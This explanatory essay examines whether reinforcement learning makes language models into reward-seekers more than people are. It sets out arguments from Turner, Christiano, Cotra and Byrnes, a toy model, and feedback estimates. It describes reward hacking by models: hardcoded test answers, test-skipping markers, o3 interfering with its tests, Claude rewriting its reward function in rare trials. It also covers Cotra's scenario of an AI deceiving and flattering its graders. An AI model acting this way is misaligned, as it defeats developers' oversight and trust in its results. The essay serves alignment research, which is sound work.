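# Optimization intensity: do AI systems trained by reinforcement learning end up closer to reward-seekers than people do?

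## Why is human learning used as evidence about AI motives?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, the attempt gets a score called the reward, and training changes the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of language models now rely heavily on this method, which raises the question of whether the finished model pursues the things that earned it reward or the reward itself.

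Human brains learn partly through a process similar to reinforcement learning. A good meal or a friend's laugh sets off signals in a person's brain that strengthen whatever led to it. Yet most people grow up caring about food and friends, and hardly at all about the signals. People are also the only highly intelligent learners shaped partly by reward whose adult motives anyone has observed for long. Some researchers therefore treat human learning as evidence that an AI system trained on reward need not care much about reward either.

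### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network, which is a very large number of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths, called weights, store what the model has learned, and training the model means changing them.

In pretraining, the first stage, the network predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the prediction. This stage involves no reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, reports that pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of text, including text about AI systems and how people train them.

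Developers then refine this base model, usually by first having it imitate examples of good answers and then using reinforcement learning. Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts a list of dates. The model writes an attempt, and a grader scores it. The grader can be another model or a person, but here it is a program that runs the function against a set of tests and returns 1 if the answers are right and 0 if they are wrong. The update then makes high-scoring responses more probable, which is how *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes the standard procedure. Over many such tasks, the model's policy (its mapping from situations to actions) shifts towards whatever has scored well.

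One common algorithm, GRPO, has the model try the same task several times and compares each attempt with the rest of the group. If two attempts out of eight pass, the average reward is 0.25. The two successes are 0.75 above that average and the six failures are 0.25 below it. After some rescaling, these differences set the direction and size of each change to the model. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes two restraints on these changes, a limit on how far a single update can move the policy and a penalty for straying too far from the language the model learned earlier.

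In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made ChatGPT practical, developers train a separate model to predict which answers people prefer and use its predictions as the reward. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces that model with a mechanical check, like the tests for the date function. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) writes in *2025 LLM Year in Review* that this second method became a major stage of training in 2025.

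In reinforcement learning, the reward is a number used to update the model's weights. The model does not ordinarily receive it the way a dog receives a biscuit. Whether the model also comes to care about that number is a separate question.

### Scoring well, cheating and wanting the score

Suppose this training produces two coding agents, one that wants the date function to work and one that wants the grader's approval. ("Wants" is shorthand here for what an agent would choose if it had to give up one to get the other.) As long as the tests are good, both agents write a correct function and score 1, so a high score is compatible with either motive. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains that motives are so difficult to measure because the two kinds of model behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

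Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well without doing the intended task. An agent might look up the answers that the tests expect and write them straight into the function, which would then fail on other inputs. This behaviour also doesn't establish the agent's motive. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, describe a model that always adds a marker telling the test software to skip the difficult tests. Such a model may have picked up a narrow habit and may never reason about the grader. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* likewise distinguishes reward hacking, which includes rote hardcoding of test answers, from the classic reward-seeker, which wants high reward on the current episode, the stretch of work that a single reward covers.

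A reward-seeker represents what earns it reward and chooses actions because it expects them to be rewarded. Højmark and colleagues apply the term whether the system values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as keeping developers from modifying it. The second coding agent is a reward-seeker even if it never cheats. It writes honest code when a careful grader rewards honest code. The problem is that it would write something else if it believed the grader preferred that.

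So reward hacking and reward-seeking can each occur without the other. But sophisticated hacks across many kinds of task are harder to explain by narrow habits, and Højmark and colleagues expect models that find such hacks to be reward-seekers more often.

### Turner's pizza example

The best-known argument from human learning is in AI researcher Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner argues against the common assumption that a system trained by reinforcement learning will, more or less by definition, try to maximize its reward. Turner calls such a system a "reward optimizer", meaning an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward.

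The argument uses the example of going for pizza with friends after work. Before the first bite, you have a series of thoughts. It will be fun to see your friends, and the pizza shop is nearby. You have just ordered, so you take out your wallet. The slice is in front of you and you are hungry, so you lift it. Once it is close to your mouth, you bite.

The taste of pizza releases reward in your brain, which triggers credit assignment, the process of working out the causes of an outcome in order to strengthen or weaken them. Credit assignment picks out many of the thoughts that led to the pizza and makes them more likely in similar situations. These thoughts are about friends, a shop, a wallet and a slice of pizza, not about reward. After enough such evenings, you come to like pizza and going out with friends, because those were the thoughts available to strengthen.

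Turner then changes one detail. Suppose that on the same evening you had been thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding". The taste and the reward are the same, but credit assignment now strengthens the thought about reward, because it was one of the causes. You become slightly more inclined to act in order to get reward. Turner regards this as a real path to wireheading, which means stimulating one's own reward signal directly instead of doing the things that normally trigger it. But you were presumably also thinking about where the shop was, so the thought about reward gets only part of the credit.

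The effect of a reward therefore depends on what the learner was thinking when the reward arrived. If the coding agent wrote a successful date function by reasoning about months and sort order, training strengthens that kind of reasoning. Training strengthens reasoning about the grader only if the agent was also doing some of that and it helped produce the success.

The second part of the argument is about foresight. A person may know that cocaine would be intensely rewarding and still avoid it because they foresee that it would make them stop caring about their dog. On Turner's account, people usually do not wirehead because the person they would become conflicts with the values they have already learned. A capable AI system that had come to care about its task might avoid seizing control of its reward for the same reason.

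Human motives are more mixed than the cocaine example suggests. Turner grants that some people care strongly about reward for its own sake and that many care about it weakly. In a footnote to the essay, Turner also guesses that most people, offered either pizza without the pleasure or the pleasure without pizza, would take the pleasure unless they were really hungry. Others doubt that human restraint has much to do with values. In the discussion under Turner's follow-up, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025), one commenter suggested that many people would try wireheading if they could do it reliably, and that people avoid drugs largely because drugs are a bad way of getting reward. If that is right, the cocaine case is weaker evidence than it looks. The human evidence does support the modest claim that a learner can be shaped by reward for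 decades and still put other things first.

Turner wrote the follow-up because people kept asking whether cheating by language models had refuted the 2022 essay. Turner argued that nearly all of the observed cheating consists of unintended solutions, such as hardcoded test answers, which is different from pursuing the reward signal. As evidence, Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude, step by step, towards rewriting its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This is good evidence against a strong urge to tamper in that model, but a reward-seeker could do whatever it expects the grader to reward without tampering, and Turner acknowledges that nobody had a reliable test for that.

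Another commenter there described a motive between those of the two coding agents, which makes reward-seeking a matter of degree. On this reading, OpenAI's o3 really did want to "solve the task", but understood the task loosely enough to include interfering with the code that tested it. Such an agent wants the tests to come out as passed, which is closer to wanting reward than to wanting what the developers had in mind. The commenter doubted, though, that o3 would short-circuit its own reward if it could.

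The follow-up also withdraws part of the original argument, and for language models this matters more than the dispute over cheating. A child loves its parents and the family dog years before it learns that brains have a reward system, so it already has other values by then. In 2022 Turner expected AI systems to develop in the same order and to start thinking about reward too late for it to become their main motive. But a language model has read about reward, graders and reinforcement learning during pretraining. On its first coding task, it can already think that a certain answer will score well, and training can strengthen that thought. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously.

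### Why the comparison is with a lifetime

People often confuse this analogy with another one about evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes, yet people use contraception. Turner's essay uses this point against the argument that selecting systems for high reward must yield systems that want reward. The point works as a counterexample to that general rule. It is much less useful than the pizza example as a model of how reinforcement learning forms motives, because evolution differs from reinforcement learning in both its process and its criterion.

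The closest human counterpart to AI training is within-lifetime learning, which is everything a brain learns between birth and death, including what it learns from a bite of pizza. Evolution works differently. It acts on genomes, which build brains that learn for decades, but the genes a person passes on carry almost nothing of what that person learned. Quintin Pope's *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* describes this as optimization on two levels. An outer process searches over learners, and each learner starts from scratch, takes billions of learning steps before the outer process takes one, and is then deleted. Developers do not train AI systems that way. When a model writes a date function that passes its tests, the update changes the same weights that wrote it, and the changed network goes on to the next task.

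The criterion also differs between evolution and learning in the brain. Evolution favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, whereas a brain's reward signals respond to things like taste, pain and other people's company. Someone who decides against having children and spends the time on good food and old friends has departed a long way from what evolution selected for, but may be following their own reward quite closely. To find out whether a learner comes to care about its reward, one has to look at the reward it learned from, which for a person is the signal in the brain. Evolution still matters to the comparison because it built the innate drives, such as hunger, that produce much of that signal.

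Even the learning a person does over a lifetime is an imperfect match for AI training. Turner later added a note limiting the 2022 essay to training methods that adjust behaviour directly, without learning a model of the world to plan with, but people plan constantly.

One can accept the comparison between AI training and a human lifetime but still question how far it extends, because the two differ in optimization intensity. Outcomes change a network in training far more, and far more precisely, than they change a person's brain, so networks may end up closer to reward-seekers than people do. This claim is much weaker than saying that networks will care only about reward.

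## Why might more intense training produce reward-seekers?

Good work usually earns a high score, but there are often ways to score slightly higher than good work alone would. The argument from intensity is that training builds on these small differences in score, and that a network, unlike a person, gets enough training for them to matter.

1. Where reward and the intended task come apart, a policy aimed at reward scores higher than a policy aimed at the task.
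2. Training strengthens whatever scores higher, and more training, or more precise training, picks up smaller advantages.
3. Outcomes change a network more, and more precisely, than they change a person's brain.
4. So networks end up closer to reward-seekers than people do.

The parts of this argument come from different people. The AI alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra have argued for premises 1 and 2. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, holds similar views on both, though he also wrote one of the main replies to Christiano. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Byrnes starts from the claim that reinforcement learning tends to create models that systematically score high on their reward function. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he adds that continued learning fits a system's motivations to that function more and more closely.

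Premise 3 is about brains as much as networks. Byrnes remarks in *Thoughts on AI is easy to control by Pope and Belrose* that a person can harbor a secret desire for years, and think millions of thoughts in that time, without the brain necessarily overwriting the desire. This example would suggest that learning in the brain leaves much of what is already there unchanged, though it isn't a measurement. A critic replied by asking why anyone should expect the human reward system to overwrite such desires, and how Byrnes knew that it wasn't doing so.

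The closest thing to a direct statement of the whole argument is an aside in a comment thread about what human motives can tell us. The commenter wrote that people care about reward more than one would guess from the amount of reinforcement learning they can do in a lifetime, and guessed that other systems in the brain explain the difference. The commenter was assuming that the amount of reinforcement learning matters and that a human lifetime contains fairly little of it, which is most of the argument. But if the commenter is right, people are also an awkward baseline, because the amount of training doesn't fully explain how much they care about reward.

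### Christiano's selection argument

Suppose the coding agent writes its date function and explains it to a person who grades the two together and gives slightly higher marks to explanations that sound confident. An agent that only wants to do the job well mentions a rare date format it could not check, while an agent that considers what the grader will like leaves that out. The two agents usually write the same thing, but when they differ, the second tends to score higher.

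In a comment on Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target*, Christiano argued that once a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to outperform trying to complete the task. Training usually relies on gradient descent, which adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would improve the result, so over time it should favour the policy aimed at reward. Christiano didn't offer this as a theorem, but if one model does better than another by the measure that training improves, that is a strong reason to expect training to produce the better-scoring one.

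Reward-seekers have an advantage because errors can occur at each step between the agent's work and the update to its weights. After the agent does the task, a grader judges the work, a computer records a score, and the score changes the weights. A grader can overlook a bug, and a faulty script can record a pass for code that never ran. When such an error is exploitable, an agent that aims for the recorded score can gain reward that an agent that cares only about the work would miss.

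Turner replied that this explains why one might expect a certain result, but not how training would produce it. In his essay, he also objects more specifically that selecting for reward equally selects for anything that always accompanies reward. Suppose an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Training then favours agents that want reward, agents that want to reach the goal and agents that like red things, because all three score the same. This is correct, and it means the argument depends heavily on premise 1. If getting reward and doing the task always coincided during training, a policy aimed at reward would have no advantage to select for, however long training went on.

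Turner limited the essay to methods that do not plan. Another reply, from a commenter on *When is reward ever the optimization target*, is that such a method can still produce a network that has learned to plan, and this network may plan for reward. Whether it does will depend on the environment, on how much computation and data go into training, and on how far training has converged. If that's right, we can't settle the question from the algorithm alone, and we also have to consider the amount of training.

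### Why varied tasks might favour asking what will be rewarded

Cotra's version of the argument, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), depends on varied training. Cotra imagines a company called Magma that trains a single model, Alex, on everything from software and forecasting to games and business advice, with people scoring much of its work. Cotra assumes that the training succeeds, so Alex is good at planning and understands how Magma trains it. Cotra expects Alex to end up "playing the training game", which means behaving in whatever way looks best to the people in charge and knowingly going against their intentions when that gets more reward.

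Fixed rules can work very well when tasks are all alike. An agent that only ever writes date functions can learn a few dozen habits that nearly always pass the tests, and it has little to gain from thinking about graders. Magma might be able to choose a narrow set of tasks in which being helpful and honest always earned the highest reward, though Cotra thinks this would be difficult. But a habit learned from writing date functions is useless for predicting an election or advising a shop, whereas the question "How can I maximize reward in this episode?" applies to all three. Cotra argues in the *Appendices* to the essay that asking this question probably works better than following a rule like "do something basically reasonable", and that its advantage grows as Alex meets unfamiliar situations more often.

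Some researchers hope for the opposite effect, because variety in training can also remove mistaken goals. In one experiment that Cotra describes, an agent learned to collect a gem that was always yellow from a maze. When it later had to choose between non-yellow gems and other yellow things, it chose the yellow things. Training with gems of many colours would probably have prevented this. Similarly, scores from many sorts of people might teach Alex to ignore any one grader's biases and be honest. Cotra grants that Alex would be less sure who was grading it and might therefore manipulate people less. But Alex would still know that it was a model in training, and it could look for clues about the grader or use tactics like flattery that work on nearly everyone.

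Turner's essay allows that a broad curriculum may strengthen thinking about reward through many tasks at once, from mazes to sonnets, while each task strengthens its own special skills only in a narrow setting. Turner adds that the same training selects just as hard for agents that do the rewarded activities, and that wanting reward is only one motive for doing them. An agent can also ask "What does this person need?" about every task. Variety therefore explains why training might favour a general aim over many separate habits, but Cotra still needs the claim that aiming at reward scores higher to explain why that aim would be reward.

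Cotra believes this because graders make mistakes. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, and Alex had worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, Alex would probably have earned more reward by keeping quiet or softening the news. More careful graders would make such cases rarer. But on Cotra's account, honesty can match the training game only if training contains no situation where Alex could see that dishonesty would earn more reward. Even then, the two policies would earn equal reward, which leaves open which one Alex learns.

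Cotra gives two reasons to doubt that Alex would form good habits early in training and keep them, as people often do. Children learn not to steal at an age when adults easily catch them, and most grow into adults who don't steal even when they could get away with it. First, Alex might pick up some other early habit instead, such as curiosity, and even a real dislike of clever tricks would have to survive a long run of rewards for deception. Second, unlike a child, Alex might already understand reward well enough after pretraining to adopt the policy of maximizing it almost at once.

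Cotra's claim is about behaviour. In an exchange with Turner, Cotra took no position on whether Alex would value reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, and argued only that training would favour the strategy of working out what earns the most reward. Either kind of system is a reward-seeker as Højmark and colleagues use the term.

### Cotra's challenge to critics

Gradient descent doesn't find the best possible network, so a critic could doubt that it will find the reward-aimed policy even if that policy scores higher. Cotra answers that gradient descent may fall short in many strange ways, but probably not in the particular ways most convenient for us. She challenges anyone who disagrees to predict the failures in advance.

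The *Appendices* describe the kind of experiment that would change Cotra's mind. A critic would first show that a pretrained model has some ability, such as recognising red, and then design rewards that favour using it, for example by rewarding the model whenever it approaches a red object. Before training, the critic would predict that the model will do some other particular thing, such as approach purple objects, because that is more natural for gradient descent. The prediction would then have to come true. Cotra wants to see many such successes, in different domains, because expecting a capable model not to play the training game amounts to claiming to know a way in which gradient descent consistently fails to produce the behaviour that the rewards favour.

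This is a reasonable demand of someone who thinks training will pass over a policy with a clear advantage, but it is less fair to someone who thinks the advantage is tiny or missing. The agent that learned to chase yellow things would not meet the challenge, since yellow things and gems earned exactly the same reward during training, and gradient descent had not missed a better-rewarded policy. Cotra accepts a related point. If an honest policy earned almost as much reward as playing the training game, she writes, some natural tendency towards honesty might determine which policy training produces. But she expects the difference in reward to be too large for that, because people have big blind spots when they hand out rewards.

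### A toy model

A simple calculation shows how the size of the advantage and the amount of training trade off. It is an idealization. Imagine that a network has only two policies, one aimed at the task and one aimed at reward, and that it uses one or the other in each episode. The odds of the reward-aimed policy are the chance that the network uses it divided by the chance that it uses the other. The logarithm of these odds is convenient because equal pushes add equal amounts to it. In the model, each update raises the log-odds by

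learning rate × share of episodes where the two policies' rewards differ × size of the difference.

Suppose the network starts out using the reward-aimed policy at odds of 1 to 10,000. Suppose also that the learning rate is 0.1 and that the two policies' rewards differ in 1 episode out of 100, by 1 point, as between a pass and a fail. Each update then adds 0.1 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.001 to the log-odds of the reward-aimed policy. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is about 9.21, so the network uses the two policies equally often after about 9,200 updates. After another 9,200, the odds are 10,000 to 1 in favour of the reward-aimed policy.

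If the rewards differ in only 1 episode out of 10,000, reaching even odds takes about 921,000 updates. A learner that stops after 9,200 has moved from odds of 1 to 10,000 to odds of about 1 to 9,100, which is too small a change to notice. A learning rate 100 times smaller, with the original share of episodes, would have the same effect. One can think of imprecise credit assignment as a smaller learning rate, since part of each change goes to connections that had nothing to do with the outcome. These figures illustrate premise 2. Of two learners facing the same flawed reward, one can end up almost entirely reward-seeking while the other has hardly begun to change.

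The model favors the argument by giving the reward-aimed policy the same push at every update, however rarely the network uses it. In reality, reinforcement learning updates the network based on the attempts it makes, so a policy that it tries once in 10,000 episodes has few chances to be reinforced. The simplest mathematical version of policy training multiplies the push by 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the network uses the reward-aimed policy. The starting value of *p* then matters far more, as the table shows for the case where the rewards differ in 1 episode out of 100.

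| Starting odds of the reward-aimed policy | Updates to parity, same push at every update | Updates to parity, push depends on how often the network tries the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 4,600 | 55,000 |
| 1 to 10,000 | 9,200 | 5 million |
| 1 to 1,000,000 | 13,800 | 500 million |

If every update gives the same push, a policy that starts out 100 times rarer needs only about 4,600 more updates. If the push depends on how often the policy is used, a policy that is already rare needs roughly 100 times as many updates when it starts out 100 times rarer. Real training differs from both columns, and a real network doesn't contain two separate policies. But the comparison suggests that the outcome depends on both the amount of training and how often a network thinks about reward before training has given it any reason to.

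### Can training strengthen a thought that never occurs?

If the starting odds are zero, no amount of training raises them in either version of the model. This was Turner's original objection. An early version of *Reward is not the optimization target* argued that an agent that never thinks about reward before getting it will not become a reward optimizer, because credit assignment would have no such thoughts to strengthen. Turner compared thinking about reward with thinking about wallpaper. An agent that puts away trash in a blue room could in principle reason that tidying up will lead to the wall being blue, but nobody expects it to, and Turner asked why anyone should expect it to reason about reward.

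The objection would rule out too much if stated that strongly. Christiano pointed out that GPT-3, an early language model, must have begun to represent what words mean at some point in training, although it started with no such representations. Gradient descent can evidently build new ways of thinking as well as strengthen old ones. Turner revised the essay to claim only that the most direct way for an agent to become a reward optimizer is to have already made some decisions for the sake of reward. Turner still thinks that training extends existing ideas more easily than it creates new ones, just as someone who already runs from wolves can readily learn to run from bears. So the odds at the start may be very low, but they are not zero. They may not even be very low for a language model that has read about graders and reinforcement learning.

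A sceptic in the discussion of Cotra's essay made a more moderate version of the objection, arguing that reward should be a hard goal to learn because it is abstract and, unlike text or video, isn't among the network's inputs. The sceptic thought networks might learn it with enough training, but perhaps only after AI systems had become superhuman. The sceptic's opponent replied that models would certainly understand the idea of reward during training, and put the chances that they would learn it as a goal at about even. The two disagreed largely about how much training this would take, which is also what the argument from intensity is about.

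Christiano also had a more direct answer to the worry about exploration, the need to try something before learning from it. Turner's examples tend to involve dramatic actions the agent may never try, like pressing a button that controls its own reward. Christiano argued that the agent doesn't need to discover anything like that, because reward and the task already differ in ordinary work unless developers take extraordinary pains to make the reward perfect. The agent that explains its date function to a person encounters the grader's preference for confidence every time it writes an explanation. If some of its attempts happen to sound more confident than others, training can reinforce those.

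Byrnes replied that a learner's first examples may settle its goal before any of these differences matter. If reward and task completion are closely correlated in those examples, the agent might come to want either one, or both to different degrees, and Byrnes thought it hard to predict which. If it mainly comes to want task completion, and by then understands its own situation, it may avoid cases where one occurs without the other, and so never have the experiences that would teach it to want reward. Like Turner, Byrnes compared this with avoiding addictive drugs.

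Turner illustrated the same idea with fruit. An agent has learned to get raspberries, which are worth 1 point each, and now a blueberry worth 100 points lies at the end of a maze. If the agent foresees that getting the blueberry would make it want blueberries, it can stay out of the maze, and then training never reinforces getting the blueberry. One commenter objected that an agent with that much foresight would also foresee the 100 points, and predicted that EfficientZero, an existing algorithm that plans using a learned model of its environment, would go for the blueberry. Whether an agent does so depends on whether it chooses by the reward it predicts or by the values it has already learned, and an agent can predict reward without choosing on that basis.

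An agent that wants to keep its values may also have reason to seek reward rather than avoid it. As Byrnes explained in the same discussion, avoiding the blueberry makes sense if each reward strengthens the particular wants that led to it. But if training selects between whole policies by their total scores, a raspberry-lover should collect blueberries, because a high score makes its policy, including its love of raspberries, more likely to survive. Cotra makes a similar point in the *Appendices*: an AI system with a long-term aim of its own has a reason to earn high reward now, because this makes future models more likely to share that aim. Such a system would be a reward-seeker for as long as training lasted.

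Another commenter found Byrnes's story plausible where reward matches the task almost perfectly except in a few extreme cases, such as the AI seizing control of its own reward, because an agent can recognise those cases and avoid them. The commenter found it less plausible where small mismatches are everywhere. For example, an AI trained on human feedback can almost always do slightly better by considering what the person will approve of, so it cannot avoid such mismatches and still do its work.

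Byrnes agreed that a steady advantage favours the reward-aimed policy if everything else is equal, but everything else may not be. Training often includes regularization, which pushes the network towards, for instance, simpler solutions or smaller changes. This could favour the task-aimed policy even if that policy regularly scored a little lower. In the simplest version of the toy model, suppose that regularization subtracts 0.002 from the log-odds of the reward-aimed policy at every update. The policy's higher reward adds only 0.001, so the policy becomes rarer as training continues. If the rewards differed in 3 episodes out of 100 instead of 1, the higher reward would add 0.003, and longer training would favour the reward-aimed policy again.

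## Do networks get more reward feedback than people do?

The third premise of the argument from intensity is that outcomes change a network more, and more precisely, than they change a brain. The amount of feedback should be easier to check than the precision of the changes, because anyone who has the settings of a training run can count its rewards, but the answer depends on what one counts. Published training runs for language models contain about as many rewarded attempts as a human life might, and probably less reward information, but far more feedback on a few narrow kinds of task. That difference may matter more than the totals.

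### Rewarded attempts

Leading AI companies rarely say how much reinforcement learning they do, so the best figures come from more open developers. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of language models whose data, code and settings are all public. The 32-billion-weight reasoning model went through 750 reinforcement learning updates. For each update, it attempted 128 problems eight times each, making 750 × 128 × 8 = 768,000 graded attempts in total. The 7-billion-weight version made 716,800. The larger model's true total is somewhat higher, because the training code replaced any problem on which all eight attempts scored the same.

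The developer, Ai2, later resumed the larger model's training for another 21 days, after an original run of about five. If the pace stayed the same, the model made about 4 million attempts in all. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, went further and trained an 8-billion-weight model on mathematics problems for 7,400 updates. With 2,048 attempts per update, that comes to about 15 million. (The paper is inconsistent about whether 2,048 is the number of attempts or of problems. If it is problems, with 16 attempts at each, the total is about 240 million.)

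A human life doesn't divide neatly into attempts. Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day over 80 years is awake for about 470,000 hours. If something they do turns out clearly well or badly once an hour, they make 470,000 rewarded attempts. If it happens once a minute, they make 28 million. Spread over the same waking hours, the original Olmo run would be one attempt every 37 minutes and a run of 15 million attempts would be one every two minutes, so neither obviously provides more reward feedback than a person gets.

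Networks that play games can get vastly more reward feedback than any person does. AlphaStar learned the strategy game StarCraft II partly by playing against versions of itself. A 2026 LessWrong post that disputes Byrnes's views on how efficiently brains learn puts this self-play at about 13,300 years of game time, which is about 250 times the waking hours of an 80-year life. At ten minutes a game, that is about 700 million games, each with a winner and a loser. Language models get less feedback than these networks because each attempt takes much more computation to produce.

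The comparison also changes for a single skill. Mathematics made up about 29% of Olmo's training problems, so the larger model probably made around 220,000 attempts at mathematics in its first five days of reinforcement learning. A pupil who solves 20 problems every school day for 12 years gets through about 43,000. The pupil's other rewards come from sources such as meals, friends and games, and what pleases a friend won't impress a maths teacher. A network's rewards come from a handful of graders that score hundreds of thousands of attempts in the same way. If one of these graders has a flaw, the network has a great many chances to learn it.

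Ettinger and colleagues saw one effect of this concentration when they compared training on a single kind of task with training on a mixture. The single-task runs reached higher reward on their own kind of task but didn't reliably do better on separate tests. The researchers suggest that mixing tasks may prevent some reward hacking.

### Why a pass or fail carries at most one bit

An agent can learn more from some rewards than from others, and information theory measures the difference in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the coding agent passes its tests half the time, each result carries one bit. If it passes 99 times out of 100, the average result carries very little information, because a pass is expected and failures, though informative, are rare.

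For a pass rate *p*, the average information per attempt is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*) bits.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses this formula to compare reinforcement learning with pretraining. It gives 1 bit at a pass rate of 50%, 0.81 at 25%, 0.47 at 10% and 0.08 at 1%. The values fall symmetrically as the pass rate rises above 50%. If two of the agent's eight attempts at the date function pass, and 25% is its true pass rate, the eight results provide about 6.5 bits in total.

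A network doesn't necessarily learn from every reward it gets. With an algorithm such as GRPO, it learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts pass or all fail, because each attempt's reward then equals the group's average. Developers therefore look for problems of medium difficulty. Ettinger and colleagues removed problems that the smaller model already solved more than 62.5% of the time, and Khatri and colleagues stopped using a problem once the model's pass rate reached 90%.

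A score with more than two possible values can carry more than one bit. About a fifth of Olmo's problems were general chat, and another model graded those responses from 1 to 10. Each of these grades carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. This raises the upper limit for the original 32-billion-weight run from 768,000 bits to about 1.1 million, or a little more if some coding tasks gave partial credit.

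In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares these amounts with pretraining. In pretraining, the network predicts every token (a word or part of a word), and Ord estimates that each token supplies about 3 bits for most of the process. A text of 10,000 tokens would therefore supply about 30,000 bits. In reinforcement learning, a model that writes a response of the same length and is graded pass or fail receives at most one bit. This length is realistic, since Olmo's responses averaged more than 10,000 tokens. For tasks that take a million tokens, Ord estimates the ratio at around a million to one.

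These figures are upper limits on what a learner could take in, as Ord acknowledges, and some bits are more useful than others. Someone learning to program nearly always needs to know whether a program works, but hardly anyone needs the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. Even so, the numbers are small enough that Beren (2026), in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, finds the success of reinforcement learning puzzling. Patel's explanation is that pretraining has already made the model good enough to succeed fairly often, so reinforcement learning mostly has to make existing abilities more reliable, which takes much less information than building them from scratch.

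### A lifetime of reward in bits

Nobody has measured how much reward information a person receives. One LessWrong commenter guesses about 3 bits a second, which comes to about 5 billion bits over 1.7 billion waking seconds. That guess is for the brain's running estimate of how well things are going, which dopamine is thought to convey. For feedback on whether a whole task succeeded, the commenter suggests bits per minute or per hour.

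| Learner | Basis | Reward information |
|---|---|---|
| Person, 80 years | 3 bits a second | 5 billion bits |
| Person, 80 years | 1 bit a minute | 28 million bits |
| 8-billion-weight mathematics model | 15 million attempts | at most 15 million bits |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion weights, extended run | about 4 million attempts | at most 6 million bits |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion weights, original run | 768,000 attempts | at most 1.1 million bits |
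| Person, 80 years | 1 bit an hour | 470,000 bits |

The human estimates differ by a factor of about 10,000, and every network in the table falls between them. The highest estimate isn't quite a fair comparison, because a brain's running estimate comes partly from its own predictions, such as the pleasure of seeing a waiter approach with the food. Some reinforcement learning algorithms also train a network to predict reward at every step, but nobody counts those predictions as information from the grader. One bit an hour, however, is surely too low, because taste, pain and other people's reactions come in degrees and arrive throughout the day, long before anyone could say whether a task had succeeded. In any case, the table doesn't support the claim that language models receive more reward information than people.

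Much of what people learn from experience isn't reward information. Patel gives the example of an entrepreneur who has started several companies. She has learned a great deal from them, but very little of it came from the single bit of information about whether the last one succeeded. She also learned from how customers behaved and what her employees found difficult, and would have learned most of this whether or not the company succeeded. So a person can become much more capable without most of the learning coming from reward, which fits the idea that rewards leave much of a person's motivation unchanged.

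A low number of bits doesn't rule out a shift toward reward-seeking in networks, because choosing between policies that a network already has takes very little information. The toy model started with odds of 1 to 10,000 for the reward-aimed policy, and bringing these to even odds takes log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits of evidence. The ceiling for the original Olmo run is more than 80,000 times as high. Most of those bits are about whether the mathematics was right, though, so they can't distinguish between two policies that both get it right. The choice between the two depends on how often they would have scored differently, which can't be determined from the total number of bits.

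### Computation

Reinforcement learning has so far used a small but growing share of the computation for training language models. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours (a GPU is the type of chip most developers use for training) for the reinforcement learning of R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, equal to 3.75% of its pretraining computation. For Olmo's 32-billion-weight model, the main pretraining run used about 40,700 GPU-days. The first reinforcement learning run used about 1,100 GPU-days, or 3% of that amount, and the extension brought the total to about 5,800, or 14%. Khatri and colleagues also note that OpenAI increased reinforcement learning computation more than tenfold from its o1 model to o3.

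More computation doesn't always mean more rewards. If developers use 100 times as much computation but move from tasks of 10,000 tokens to tasks of a million, the model gets about the same number of graded attempts as before. The growth in computation may also become hard to sustain. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates that developers typically need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the improvement from letting a model use 100 times as much computation on its answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls the data on this thin. If Ord's estimate is roughly right, developers who rely on reinforcement learning for further progress will need far more of it, and the published runs will soon be a poor guide to the largest ones.

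The brain's computation can be compared with a network's only very roughly. The LessWrong post that disputes Byrnes's views uses a figure of about 150 trillion synapses, the connections between brain cells. If each passes on one signal a second, a round number chosen for illustration, a brain handles about 2.5 × 10²³ signals in a waking lifetime. By the usual rules of thumb, pretraining the larger Olmo model took about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and its original reinforcement learning run took about 2 × 10²¹. Counting each signal as one operation, a brain's waking lifetime involves about a quarter as much computation as the pretraining and more than 100 times as much as the reinforcement learning.

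However, a signal at a synapse may be equivalent to many arithmetic operations. The post cites a study in which it took an artificial network of five to eight layers to imitate a single brain cell in detail. The brain also uses its computation for seeing, walking and everything else, so the share used to learn from reward could be tiny.

### Does all that text count?

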